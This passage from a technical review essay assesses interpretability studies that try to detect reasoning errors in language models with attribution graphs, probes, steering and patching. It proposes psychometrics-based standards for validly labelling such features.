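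With the transcoders in place, they built an attribution graph for each reasoning step, at its last token. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the likeliest next tokens. The edges record how strongly one node influenced another, traced backwards from the output. The team then kept only the most influential part of the graph, for example the part that accounts for 80% of the influence, and reduced it to three groups of statistics:

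- Overall figures, such as the number of active latents, the probability of the top next token and the entropy (spread) of the output probabilities.
- Properties of the nodes, such as the average and maximum activation, their influence, and how many latents are active in each layer.
- The shape of the graph, such as its density, its most central nodes and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

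Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. A directed graph with V nodes has V(V − 1) possible edges, so one with 5 nodes and 6 edges has a density of 6/20 = 0.3. A classifier made of many small decision trees then learned to predict from these statistics whether a step was wrong.

The data came from three domains: nested true-or-false expressions (Boolean), nested arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K. Wrong steps were rare, at 0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6% of steps respectively. For the two artificial domains, the team kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model, with some manual review. On about 700 artificial steps, human annotators agreed with that model 84% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.26. Most of the disagreements were about steps after an earlier error, which the team then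 removed.

The table gives the AUROC on each domain. The output-based baselines use only the model's scores for the next token.

| Classifier | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output-based baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Graph classifier trained on Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
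| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Graph classifier trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The graph classifier beat every baseline within its own domain, and by a wide margin on arithmetic. Even on arithmetic, it would be hard to use as an alarm, because to catch 95% of the wrong steps it has to flag 37% of the right ones. In 10,000 steps, it would flag nearly 3,800, of which 114 would be real errors.

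Zhao and colleagues' linear probe is surprisingly weak. Sun and colleagues detected wrong sums from hidden states with over 90% accuracy, though they used another model and read the hidden states at the equals sign. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole step, which may have blurred the signal. Their best linear probe for Boolean and GSM8K read layer 0, where the model has not yet computed anything. So the results do not establish that graphs contain information about errors that hidden states lack.

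These results also don't establish that the classifier responds to the error itself. Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. These did just as well on GSM8K (0.703 against 0.702), and reached 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean. A large part of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the mistake. It could reflect a computation that is already going wrong, or just a step that is likely to go wrong. The classifier kept its lead on arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so the number of operators cannot explain all of the signal. But the team did not compare the classifier with a text baseline, and a step's position, its length or the expression still to be solved could explain much of the rest.

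They describe their results as structural signatures of error, but the graph's shape contributed least. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about shape lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node properties lowered it to 0.883. "Unusual activation statistics" would better describe what the arithmetic classifier detects.

These counts and averages have an advantage over a single latent because they do not require the same latents to reappear after retraining. When the team trained the transcoders further on chat data, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in each domain. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because the team did not retrain them from random weights.

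### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair errors. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active latent in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set this latent to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

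In the other case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −1 − 41 = −42. When the team strengthened a multiplication latent, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

The authors conclude that the signatures are causally involved in errors. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence for this, and the paper does not report what happens when the same change is made to other latents or to correct steps. More importantly, both latents seem to represent multiplication rather than errors, with activation that was too strong in one case and too weak in the other. Setting such a latent to zero would presumably disrupt many correct multiplications. The cases suggest that an error can be an ordinary feature activating at the wrong time. If so, there may be no separate "error" latent to find.

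### Do errors in different domains share a feature?

The graph classifier transferred poorly between domains. Trained on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best output-based baseline, and training on GSM8K helped little or not at all in the other domains. The exception was the transfer from Boolean to arithmetic, which scored 0.696. That score is far too high to be chance, because the arithmetic test set had about 370 wrong steps. But both domains consist of nested brackets that the model simplifies one pair at a time, so the shared signal may come from the format. Scores on the Boolean test set are much less certain, with a standard error of around 0.04, because it had only about 50 wrong steps.

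Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on all three domains nearly matched the single-domain classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K. On Boolean, the score fell from 0.759 to 0.652. Good results from joint training would not show that the domains share a signature, because decision trees can separate steps by domain and then apply a different rule to each. A better test is to train on two domains and evaluate on the third, but the paper does not report this.

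Attribution graphs also differ between right and wrong answers when a model answers from retrieved documents. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that graphs for correct answers were deeper and showed more even use of the evidence. This extends the method to another task, but it does not show that a classifier trained on one task would work on the other.

Probes on hidden states show a similar pattern. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, although new probes trained on each of those datasets worked well. On a fourth dataset, the original probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe scored 0.99 on that dataset, and its direction was almost at right angles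 to the original one. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a direction that predicted success on factual questions was close to useless on GSM8K.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model's check of its own answer would turn out. A probe trained on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on trivia questions, but a probe trained on the trivia questions scored only 0.587 on MNLI. If both had found one general error signal, transfer should have worked both ways. The trivia probe may have relied on something specific to trivia, while the MNLI probe had to use a more general signal, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

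The broadest evidence for a signal shared across tasks comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the answer was correct. For each of two models, probes for this label transferred above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type, such as two logic tasks, and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was weakest.

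However, these probes do not detect errors. A state from a valid early step can fail to produce the answer because the model has not worked it out yet, so the shared signal may be closer to "the answer is available" than to "the reasoning is sound". Successful transfer alone does not show that a feature detects errors, because a feature that tracked difficulty or completeness could also transfer very well. The same doubt applies to the transfer of Sun and colleagues' addition detectors to word problems.

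Poor transfer does not refute "reasoning error" as a construct. People can sensibly group wrong sums and bad inferences together even if a model has no single internal state for both. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not correlate. A detector of reasoning errors could similarly combine separate features for arithmetic, logic and misread questions.

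The results are evidence against the claim that any of the features tested so far measures reasoning errors in general. A classifier that works on arithmetic expressions but fails on word problems can be described at most as detecting errors in arithmetic expressions. The model may still contain a weaker general signal that the classifier missed, because training on one domain favours whatever most easily separates right from wrong steps in that domain. To find such a signal, a researcher would have to train a classifier on several kinds of error at once, with right and wrong steps matched for difficulty and format, and test it on a kind left out of training.

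## What intervening on the feature shows

A feature that separates right steps from wrong ones, even after every control for difficulty, length and wording, is still only correlated with error. To test for causation, researchers can change the text, which can show whether an error makes the feature activate, or change the feature, which can show whether its activation affects what the model does next. Papers on error features often concentrate on changing the feature, but whether it measures error depends mainly on how it responds to changes in the text.

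### The causal account of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view, a latent measures arithmetic error only if wrong sums change its activation. A feature could therefore measure error without influencing the model's answer, just as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without heating it. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues changed the model's answers by adjusting the multiplication latents, which did not measure error.

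The main objection concerns how strong the effect has to be. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers two extremes. If every variation in the attribute must change the score, and nothing else may change it, even the best intelligence test fails, because motivation also affects the result. If any effect is enough, a survey of leisure travel measures intelligence, provided that intelligence slightly raises income and income pays for travel. Under this weaker standard, a latent that responds only to solution length would also count as a valid measure of error, because a model that notices a mistake may redo the calculation, which makes the solution longer.

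Borsboom and colleagues could reply that such a measure is valid but poor. Larroulet Philippi answers that researchers call an instrument valid in order to approve its use, so applying the word to bad instruments would cause confusion. He argues that an instrument's validity depends on its purpose. For example, a common depression questionnaire that asks about sleep may be good enough to compare two regions, but in a drug trial a sleeping pill could lower the scores without relieving anyone's depression. Similarly, a feature that responds to both errors and unfinished solutions might work on a set of finished solutions, but it would mislead a developer who used it to judge a training method that makes the model finish more often.

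*Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the causal account but requires a sufficiently strong effect. It also distinguishes what a procedure could measure from what a particular set of scores did measure. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) needs only the weaker claim that a causal effect is necessary for measurement but may not be sufficient. This is the safest position for error features. An error must change the score, and the tests for difficulty, length and wording must then show that error affects the score more than those factors do.

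### Changing one digit

Eronen uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and would do so only through X. Interventions on people's moods or abilities rarely meet this condition, but interventions on text can come close.

A researcher can change the 3 in the answer to 347 + 285 = 632 to a 4. Every hidden state before that digit stays the same, so any difference in the feature at the digit or later must come from the change. The feature might be responding to the 4 itself, so the researcher also makes the opposite change in the correct sum 357 + 285 = 642. Suppose an error adds 2 to the feature's activation and a 4 in that place adds 1. Making the first sum wrong then raises the activation by 3, and making the second wrong raises it by 1. The average, 2, is the effect of error. The researcher still needs a separate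 control for surprise, because a wrong digit is usually also an unexpected one.

This test also works for errors in the model's own solution. If the preceding text is identical, a given digit produces the same hidden states whether the model generated it or the researcher typed it. A planted digit can therefore stand in for the model's own error, but it should be one that the model might well have generated, such as the wrong digit with the highest probability under the model. The researcher can also correct an error that the model made. If the feature's activation does not fall, the error was not what activated it.

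Changing the answer cannot affect a probe that reads the model before the answer, such as the addition probes of Sun and colleagues, which read it at the equals sign. These probes predict a written error rather than measure it, much as the barometer in Eronen's example can forecast a storm without causing it. They might measure something earlier, such as a faulty carry, but to show this a researcher would have to change the carry inside the model without changing the question.

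### What steering, ablation and patching can establish

Once researchers know that errors activate a feature, they can test whether the model uses it. The table compares the three usual methods.

| Method | What the researcher does | What an effect shows | Why there may be no effect anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds or subtracts a direction in the hidden state | Moving along this direction can change behaviour | Wrong layer, direction or strength |
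| Ablation | Replaces a feature or state with zero or an average | The model's behaviour depends on it | Another part of the model carries the same information |
| Patching | Copies a state from one run into another | The copied state is enough to change behaviour | The copied state does not fit its new surroundings |

A positive result can mislead too. Strong steering in almost any direction may damage the output, as may have happened when Ma and Liang steered "reasoning" latents. Steering by the same amount in a random direction is a useful control. Patching a whole hidden state copies far more than one feature. As a control, the researcher can copy a state between two correct runs, which should do little harm if the method works.

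### A strong signal that mostly separates problems

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) conclude that models internally detect their own reasoning errors but that this signal is "diagnostic, not causal". They trained linear probes on nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 competition mathematics problems. Each probe predicted whether the final answer was wrong from the hidden state at the end of the solution.

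On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five attempts agreed and 0.67 for asking the model for its confidence. The model's stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87).

The 0.95 is the best result among the five models tested on new problems, and the other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Much of the 0.95 seems to come from differences between problems. Yuan and colleagues had models attempt 50 problems five times each, then compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts on the problems that had both. The last column below converts Cohen's d into an approximate AUROC, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

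| Model | Mixed problems | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

An AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a d of about 2.3, four times the within-problem d for the same model. For the distilled reasoning model, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.447). The researchers attribute this to the small number of mixed problems, but Qwen2.5-7B had even fewer. Their text gives the range of d as 0.55 to 0.83, but neither endpoint matches their table.

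The claim that the signal appears early is even weaker. Yuan and colleagues compare the first-step AUROC of 0.79 with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step, and take the gap as proof that the model conceals what it has detected. But the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the word classifier never received. Without a question-only baseline, the whole 0.79 could reflect the question's difficulty, which Lugoloobi and colleagues could decode with probes before a model had written anything.

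How the signal changes during a solution suggests different explanations for different models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in signal between right and wrong solutions was widest at the first step, as expected if the probe tracked difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution, which fits better with a response to accumulating mistakes.

Other figures are also inconsistent. One table gives the first-step result for 89 solutions and another gives it for 200. The paper reports that the first step achieves 98% of the full solution's performance, but this is based on a full-solution AUROC of 0.80, and it would be 83% if based on the headline AUROC of 0.95.

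The error in the paper's example of a hidden error is also visible in the text. A model calculates that some cows give 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplies by 30 to get the total for a week. The probe gives this solution an error score of 0.932, while the model's stated confidence is at the maximum. The wording expresses no doubt, but any reader can see that the model should have multiplied by 7.

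### Four attempts to fix the errors

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to make the models more accurate. They began with steering, by subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden state as the model wrote:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Accuracy rose by at most 3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and 4 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. If each test used 200 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the tests could have missed a small real effect.

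The formula may also move the hidden state to the wrong place. Suppose the component along ŵ averages 10 in right solutions and 12 in wrong ones. Making a wrong solution resemble a right one would require subtracting 2. The formula instead subtracts 6 when α is 0.5 and all 12 when α is 1, which leaves a value typical of neither group. The paper's simplified code also trains the probe on rescaled hidden states but appears to steer the original ones. Unless the full code corrects for this, the steering did not follow the probe's direction.

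Next, the team sampled up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 samples, this gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model, the same three methods gave 70%, 72% and 75%. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about 90% of the problems, so a better way of choosing among them could have given much higher accuracy.

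This experiment tests how well the probe ranks attempts at the same problem. It doesn't change any hidden states, so it can't test whether the signal is causal. If a problem has six right and six wrong attempts and d is 0.55, the lowest-scoring attempt should be right about 73% of the time, versus 50% for a random choice. A probe that tracks only difficulty would do no better than chance. The poor results support the suspicion that most of the 0.95 reflects difficulty.

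The self-correction experiment doesn't test the signal's causal role either. The team asked the models to revise solutions that the probe had flagged, but this brought no improvement. Asking for revisions only when the answer really was wrong, as a perfect error detector would, gained just 1 point, because the models could rarely fix their mistakes when asked.

Patching is the most direct causal test of the four, and Yuan and colleagues rely on it most. They copied hidden states from a right attempt into a new attempt at the same problem, either completely or as a blend:

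h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct

| Change | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Complete replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |

A half-and-half blend of hidden states did far more damage than complete replacement, which suggests that the blended states were unlike anything the model normally computes. A hidden state also represents the current word and its place in the sentence, among other things, and two attempts at a problem rarely have the same wording. Patching could therefore make the output incoherent whether or not the error signal has a causal role. Copying states between two correct attempts would have tested this. If the output were still incoherent, the failure would have nothing to do with errors.

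The last row of the table shows the largest gain in the paper, 14 points for the 7B model, yet the authors describe all the interventions as failures. They are probably right not to count this gain as a success. The 7B figures are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the model went from five correct answers to seven.

The experiments support the conclusion that none of these four methods makes this probe useful for raising accuracy, but they are poor evidence that the signal has no causal role. Only steering and patching changed the hidden states, and both have faults that could hide an effect. The experiments also measured each method's effect on accuracy, but a signal might make a model hesitate or recheck its work without helping it find the right answer.

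### An error signal that affects behaviour

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured whether a model notices its errors, not just whether it fixes them. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without written reasoning. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. They summarise this with d′, a measure of sensitivity:

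d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Here d′ is about 2.05 − 0.47 = 1.58, or 1.67 from the unrounded shares. A model that could not distinguish correct from incorrect would score 0.

A probe on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer predicted the model's verdict on that answer with an AUROC of 0.986. The request to check the answer comes later, so it cannot affect this hidden state. The probe was trained on the verdict, not on whether the answer was right, and its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. The label "the model's verdict on its answer" therefore fits better than "error".

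Kumaran and colleagues also kept each trivia question fixed and changed the answer. The model accepted 59% of its own wrong answers in this set, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the same subject, and 2% of unrelated ones. Question difficulty cannot explain these differences, because every question appeared with all four kinds of answer. This is good evidence that the content of the answer affects the model's verdict. To show that the probe's score measures error, researchers would also need to measure how that score changes when a right answer replaces a wrong one.

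To test whether the hidden state at the line break affects the verdict, the team first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This destroyed the information about the answer, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on the 1,000 questions in this test. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. The share of sensitivity recovered is

(d′ after restoring − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09)

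| Position restored | Best layer | d′ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | 106% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | 107% |
| First token after the line break | none | about 0.09 | about 0% |

The hidden state at the line break is thus sufficient for most of the model's ability to detect errors. But replacing only that state with an average, while leaving the answer intact, changed d′ by no more than 0.06 at any layer. From this ablation alone, a researcher might have concluded that the line break plays no part in detecting errors.

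The likely explanation is redundancy. The last token of the answer seems to be a second source of the information at the line break, so either source would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. At layer 27, ablating that token alone reduced d′ to 0.82, while ablating it together with the line break reduced d′ to 0.31. Removing the state at the line break therefore lowered d′ by 0.51 when the last token was also ablated, but barely changed it when that token was intact. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

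This evidence is stronger than that of Yuan and colleagues because the same procedure works at some positions and fails at others. Probes could also predict the verdict from the first token after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect. Since the procedure worked elsewhere, this failure is fair evidence that the information at that token is not enough to drive the verdict.

Restoring a whole hidden state still doesn't isolate the signal the probe reads. By layer 30, the line break may hold a copy of the answer itself, and later layers could use this copy to judge the answer. A more precise experiment would restore only the component along the probe's direction, or transfer that component from an answer the model accepts to one it rejects.

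Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give a clear example of information that a model holds but does not use. They gave models a prompt that assigned a word to a key, followed by filler text and a competing assignment, and then asked for the original word. When Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong word, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues define the share of information that the model uses as

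η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the right word, H is the hidden state, Y is the model's choice, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. A low η means that the information is present but has little influence on the output. The same could be true of an error signal, although these mistakes are failures to retrieve a word, not errors of reasoning.

### From trivia to reasoning

Kumaran and colleagues chose trivia because a model that answers without written reasoning has no steps to recheck. The answers were usually one to three tokens long, so the researchers knew where to look for a judgement of the answer. In a long solution, a wrong number stays in the text, where every later step can use it. Information about the mistake may be in many places, so ablating one of them would reveal even less than it did for trivia.

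Checking a fact may also differ from checking a calculation. Kumaran and colleagues compare checking a fact to human memory, where people can often recognise a wrong answer even when they cannot recall the right one. A model may likewise check an answer differently from how it produced it. To check a sum, however, the model may have to do the sum again. In the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the components that judged a solution acted before higher layers had finished the arithmetic. Such a model may not yet have the correct result when it checks the solution.

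Even on trivia, Gemma often could not fix the errors it detected. When it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. Letting it revise its answers raised overall accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. A signal can therefore affect whether a model notices a mistake without improving accuracy much. This is another reason not to treat Yuan and colleagues' failed repairs as proof that their signal does nothing. Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reasoning models may use the same kind of signal to decide when to recheck their work.

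A researcher could test whether the model uses the feature to notice mistakes by collecting solutions in which it wrote a wrong digit and then went back to correct it. For each one, the researcher would make a copy with the right digit, measure how much the feature differs between the two, and remove that difference from the hidden states of the original. The change should cover several positions at once, in case the same information is stored in more than one, and changes of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. If the model then corrects itself less often, it uses the feature to notice mistakes. If its behaviour does not change, the feature may still measure error, as long as changing the digit reliably changes the feature.

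## Choosing a label the evidence supports

After these tests, a researcher usually has mixed results. A latent may respond when someone changes a digit and separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, yet miss nearly every multiplication error. The researcher still has to choose one name for it. Psychologists face the same decision when they publish tests, and their profession has written rules for it.

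### From evidence to a permitted interpretation

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA et al., 2014) treats validity as a property of a stated interpretation of test scores for a stated use, rather than of the test itself.

Shepard (2016) defends treating interpretation and use as a single idea. Borsboom's causal account separates them, because what a test measures does not depend on how the result is used. Each view is partly right about features. A new use cannot change what a latent responds to, but it changes how many missed errors and false alarms are acceptable.

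The Standards list five sources of validity evidence. The last column translates each into a test of a feature labelled "arithmetic error".

| Source | What test developers check | Test of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | The items cover the whole domain | Include all four operations, short and long numbers, and the model's own slips as well as planted ones |
| Response processes | People reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes | Change one digit, and check that the feature responds to the false total and not just to mismatched numbers |
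| Internal structure | The items relate to each other as the theory predicts | Compare activation across kinds of slip, which should all activate the feature if the label treats them as one thing |
| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with measures of the same construct, and less with measures of others | Compare attempts within problems, add a text baseline, and correlate the feature with a second error measure and with difficulty |
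| Consequences | Using the test has the promised effects, and any harm does not come from a fault in the test | Act on the alarms, then check whether answers improve and whether long correct solutions suffer |

Response processes also include how judges reach their judgments. If a language model labels the reasoning steps, the researcher has to check that the model applies the stated definition of an error.

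The consequences of using a feature are harder to interpret as evidence about its label. Suppose a developer penalises flagged steps during training, and the model starts to write shorter solutions. If the feature responds to length, this change is evidence against the label. If the feature measures errors correctly and shorter solutions contain fewer of them, the change doesn't count against the label, and the developer has to decide separately whether shorter solutions are desirable.

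A study does not need all five sources of evidence, but it does need support for each claim it makes. Strong support for one claim does not make up for missing support for another. For example, a within-problem AUROC of 0.9 on addition is not evidence that a feature detects errors in division.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, organises these claims as an argument. The researcher first writes down every inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then evaluates each one. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four such inferences, and each can fail for an error feature:

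- **Scoring.** The recorded number reflects the feature's activation at the step in question. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, about half the traces failed here, because the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier one.
- **Generalisation.** Results on these sums hold for other sums of the same kind.
- **Extrapolation.** Results on test sums hold for the solutions that the model writes in ordinary use.
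- **Decision.** Acting on the score does some good. Yuan and colleagues asked models to revise flagged solutions, and accuracy did not improve.

*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes five inferences in Kane's argument for a theoretical construct. An error label needs one more, from the premise that the feature is associated with wrong steps to the conclusion that it responds to the error in them. The tests for difficulty, length, wording and surprise all concern this inference.

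The same scores can be good enough for one decision and not for another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026) evaluates a checklist for setting up and docking a surgical robot. The evidence supports using the checklist for trainee feedback but not yet for accreditation. Similarly, a latent might be good enough for choosing which steps to recheck but not for certifying that a solution contains no errors.

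### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, adapts these ideas to interpretability. It groups 27 criteria under five types of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the claimed entity is a coherent concept, and measurement validity concerns whether the instrument is reliable and beats a baseline. Internal validity covers causal evidence, and external validity covers whether the claim holds under other conditions and in other models. Interpretive validity concerns whether the description goes beyond the evidence.

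The evidence then determines one of five verdicts, which Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out in this order:

| Verdict | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined construct, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing a random one of equal size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient for the behaviour, and its effect is specific |
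| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated | All five types of validity pass, within a stated scope |

A claim can also be "Underdetermined", when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, or "Disconfirmed", when the evidence contradicts it. The weakest type of validity limits the verdict, so a claim with an unreliable measurement stays at "Proposed" however good its other evidence is.

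Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates sparse-autoencoder features as weak on all five types of validity, with an overall verdict of "Proposed to Causally suggestive". It names three main gaps. Nobody has shown that a different method finds the same features, a new training run often produces a different dictionary, and researchers rarely rule out other labels. They could do so for a "deception" latent, for example, by testing it on near misses such as sarcasm or fiction. The paper also calls the usual evidence circular, because the examples used to support a label are the same ones that suggested it.

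These complaints fit much of the work on error features, but the rating is a general impression unsupported by counts. Reliability is rated as weak for most of a dictionary, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the latents in theirs reappeared in nearly every run. The rating also applies to "autoencoder features" in general, which breaks the framework's own rule, given in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy*, that a verdict always applies to a particular model and task.

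The framework has no official standing. Its site names no author or institution, and no published paper seems to accompany it. Its pages also conflict. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* places "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported". It also states that no published paper has reached "Validated", but the verdicts page gives "Validated" to a study of a tiny model trained on modular addition. The framework's criteria therefore have to be judged on their merits.

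Many of the framework's criteria suit a single feature well, especially those on reliability, baselines, near misses and rival explanations, but the order of its verdicts does not. The framework is for claims that a component carries out a computation, so a claim cannot leave "Proposed" until someone has shown that removing the component changes behaviour. A latent that responds to every wrong digit and nothing else could stay at "Proposed" because the model never uses it. Redundancy could also keep it there, as Kumaran and colleagues' results at the line break suggest. Conversely, a latent that tracks carries might move up a level while mislabelled "arithmetic error", because removing it changes how many sums the model gets wrong.

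### No binding standard for labels

No organisation appears to have adopted a binding standard for naming features. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) concludes that the field lacks even a widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

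Their own guidelines are only examples. They recommend testing on random or complete data, reporting failures, and running the method on null baselines such as scrambled labels. For autoencoder latents, they also recommend checking how many real cases the latent misses. They don't want anyone to treat such a list as proof of quality, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also find no universal method for evaluating explanations, and propose choosing between explanations by virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and falsifiability. Lin and Liu's disclosure norm is only a proposal too, and no rule yet prevents a researcher from labelling a latent "arithmetic error" on the basis of twenty examples.

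### A graded scale of labels

The scale below is one way to match a label to its evidence. Each row gives the minimum evidence a researcher should have before using the label.

| Label | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "Active on these examples" | Examples from the whole range of activation, including weak ones, with the model, layer and dictionary named |
| "Predicts wrong answers" | An AUROC with its interval, on problems that played no part in choosing or training the feature |
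| "Predicts wrong answers beyond difficulty and text" | A within-problem AUROC clearly above 0.5, and a clear gain over a text baseline that reads the same text |
| "Detects arithmetic errors in this domain" | Step labels; stronger activation on wrong steps than on right ones of equal difficulty, length and surprise; a response when a digit changes; detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of error |

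The middle two labels concern final answers and the last concerns steps, so the last can fit a latent when the middle two don't. If a model corrects nearly all its mistaken steps, even a perfect detector of those steps will barely help predict which final answers are wrong.

Two other claims need evidence outside this scale. To claim that the model itself has a unit for arithmetic errors, a researcher has to show at least that the latent returns after retraining, although a latent that doesn't return may still be a working detector. To claim that the model uses the feature to detect its mistakes, the researcher has to change the feature and observe what the model does.

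Suppose a researcher wants to label a latent "detects arithmetic errors in grade-school word problems". The results below are invented. The researcher set the pass marks in advance and tested enough items that every result falls clearly above or below its mark.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for wrong answers, new problems | above 0.5 | 0.79 |
| AUROC within problems | above 0.5 | 0.64 |
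| Gain over the text baseline, within problems | above 0 | 0.08 |
| Wrong sum scores above its matched right sum | at least 75% of pairs | 86% |
| Fires on true but unexpected statements | at most 15% | 6% |
| Fires on wrong totals that the model expected | at least 60% | 71% |
| Falls when someone corrects the model's own wrong digit | at least 75% of cases | 83% |
| Detects errors in addition and subtraction | at least 60% | 78% |
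| Detects errors in multiplication and division | at least 60% | 14% |
| Fires on correct steps | at most 12% | 9% |

The latent passes nine of the ten tests, but its one failure shows that the intended label is too broad. The latent fires on 14% of wrong multiplications and divisions, hardly more than its 9% rate on correct steps. The first three rows support the label "predicts wrong answers beyond difficulty and text" for these problems.

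"Detects errors in addition and subtraction" looks like the obvious alternative label and may well be right, but the researcher would be choosing it because of these results, so they cannot also use the results to test it. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule about revised constructs, the researcher needs to test the label on new additions and subtractions, with the same pass marks.

If the latent passes again, the full label could read "detects errors in addition and subtraction in grade-school word problems; misses most errors in multiplication and division; effect on the model's answers untested". The last part is there because *Verdict Anatomy* requires a partial verdict to name whatever remains unaddressed, so that nobody can strengthen the claim by quoting only part of it.

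Other failures require a different label, not just a narrower one. If the latent had fired on 70% of the true but unexpected statements, restricting the label to addition would not have helped, and "unexpected number" would have been a better description. Of Messick's two threats, under-representation means that the label covers too much, while a large share of irrelevant variance means that it names the wrong thing. If error and surprise explained the results equally well, the label should mention both.

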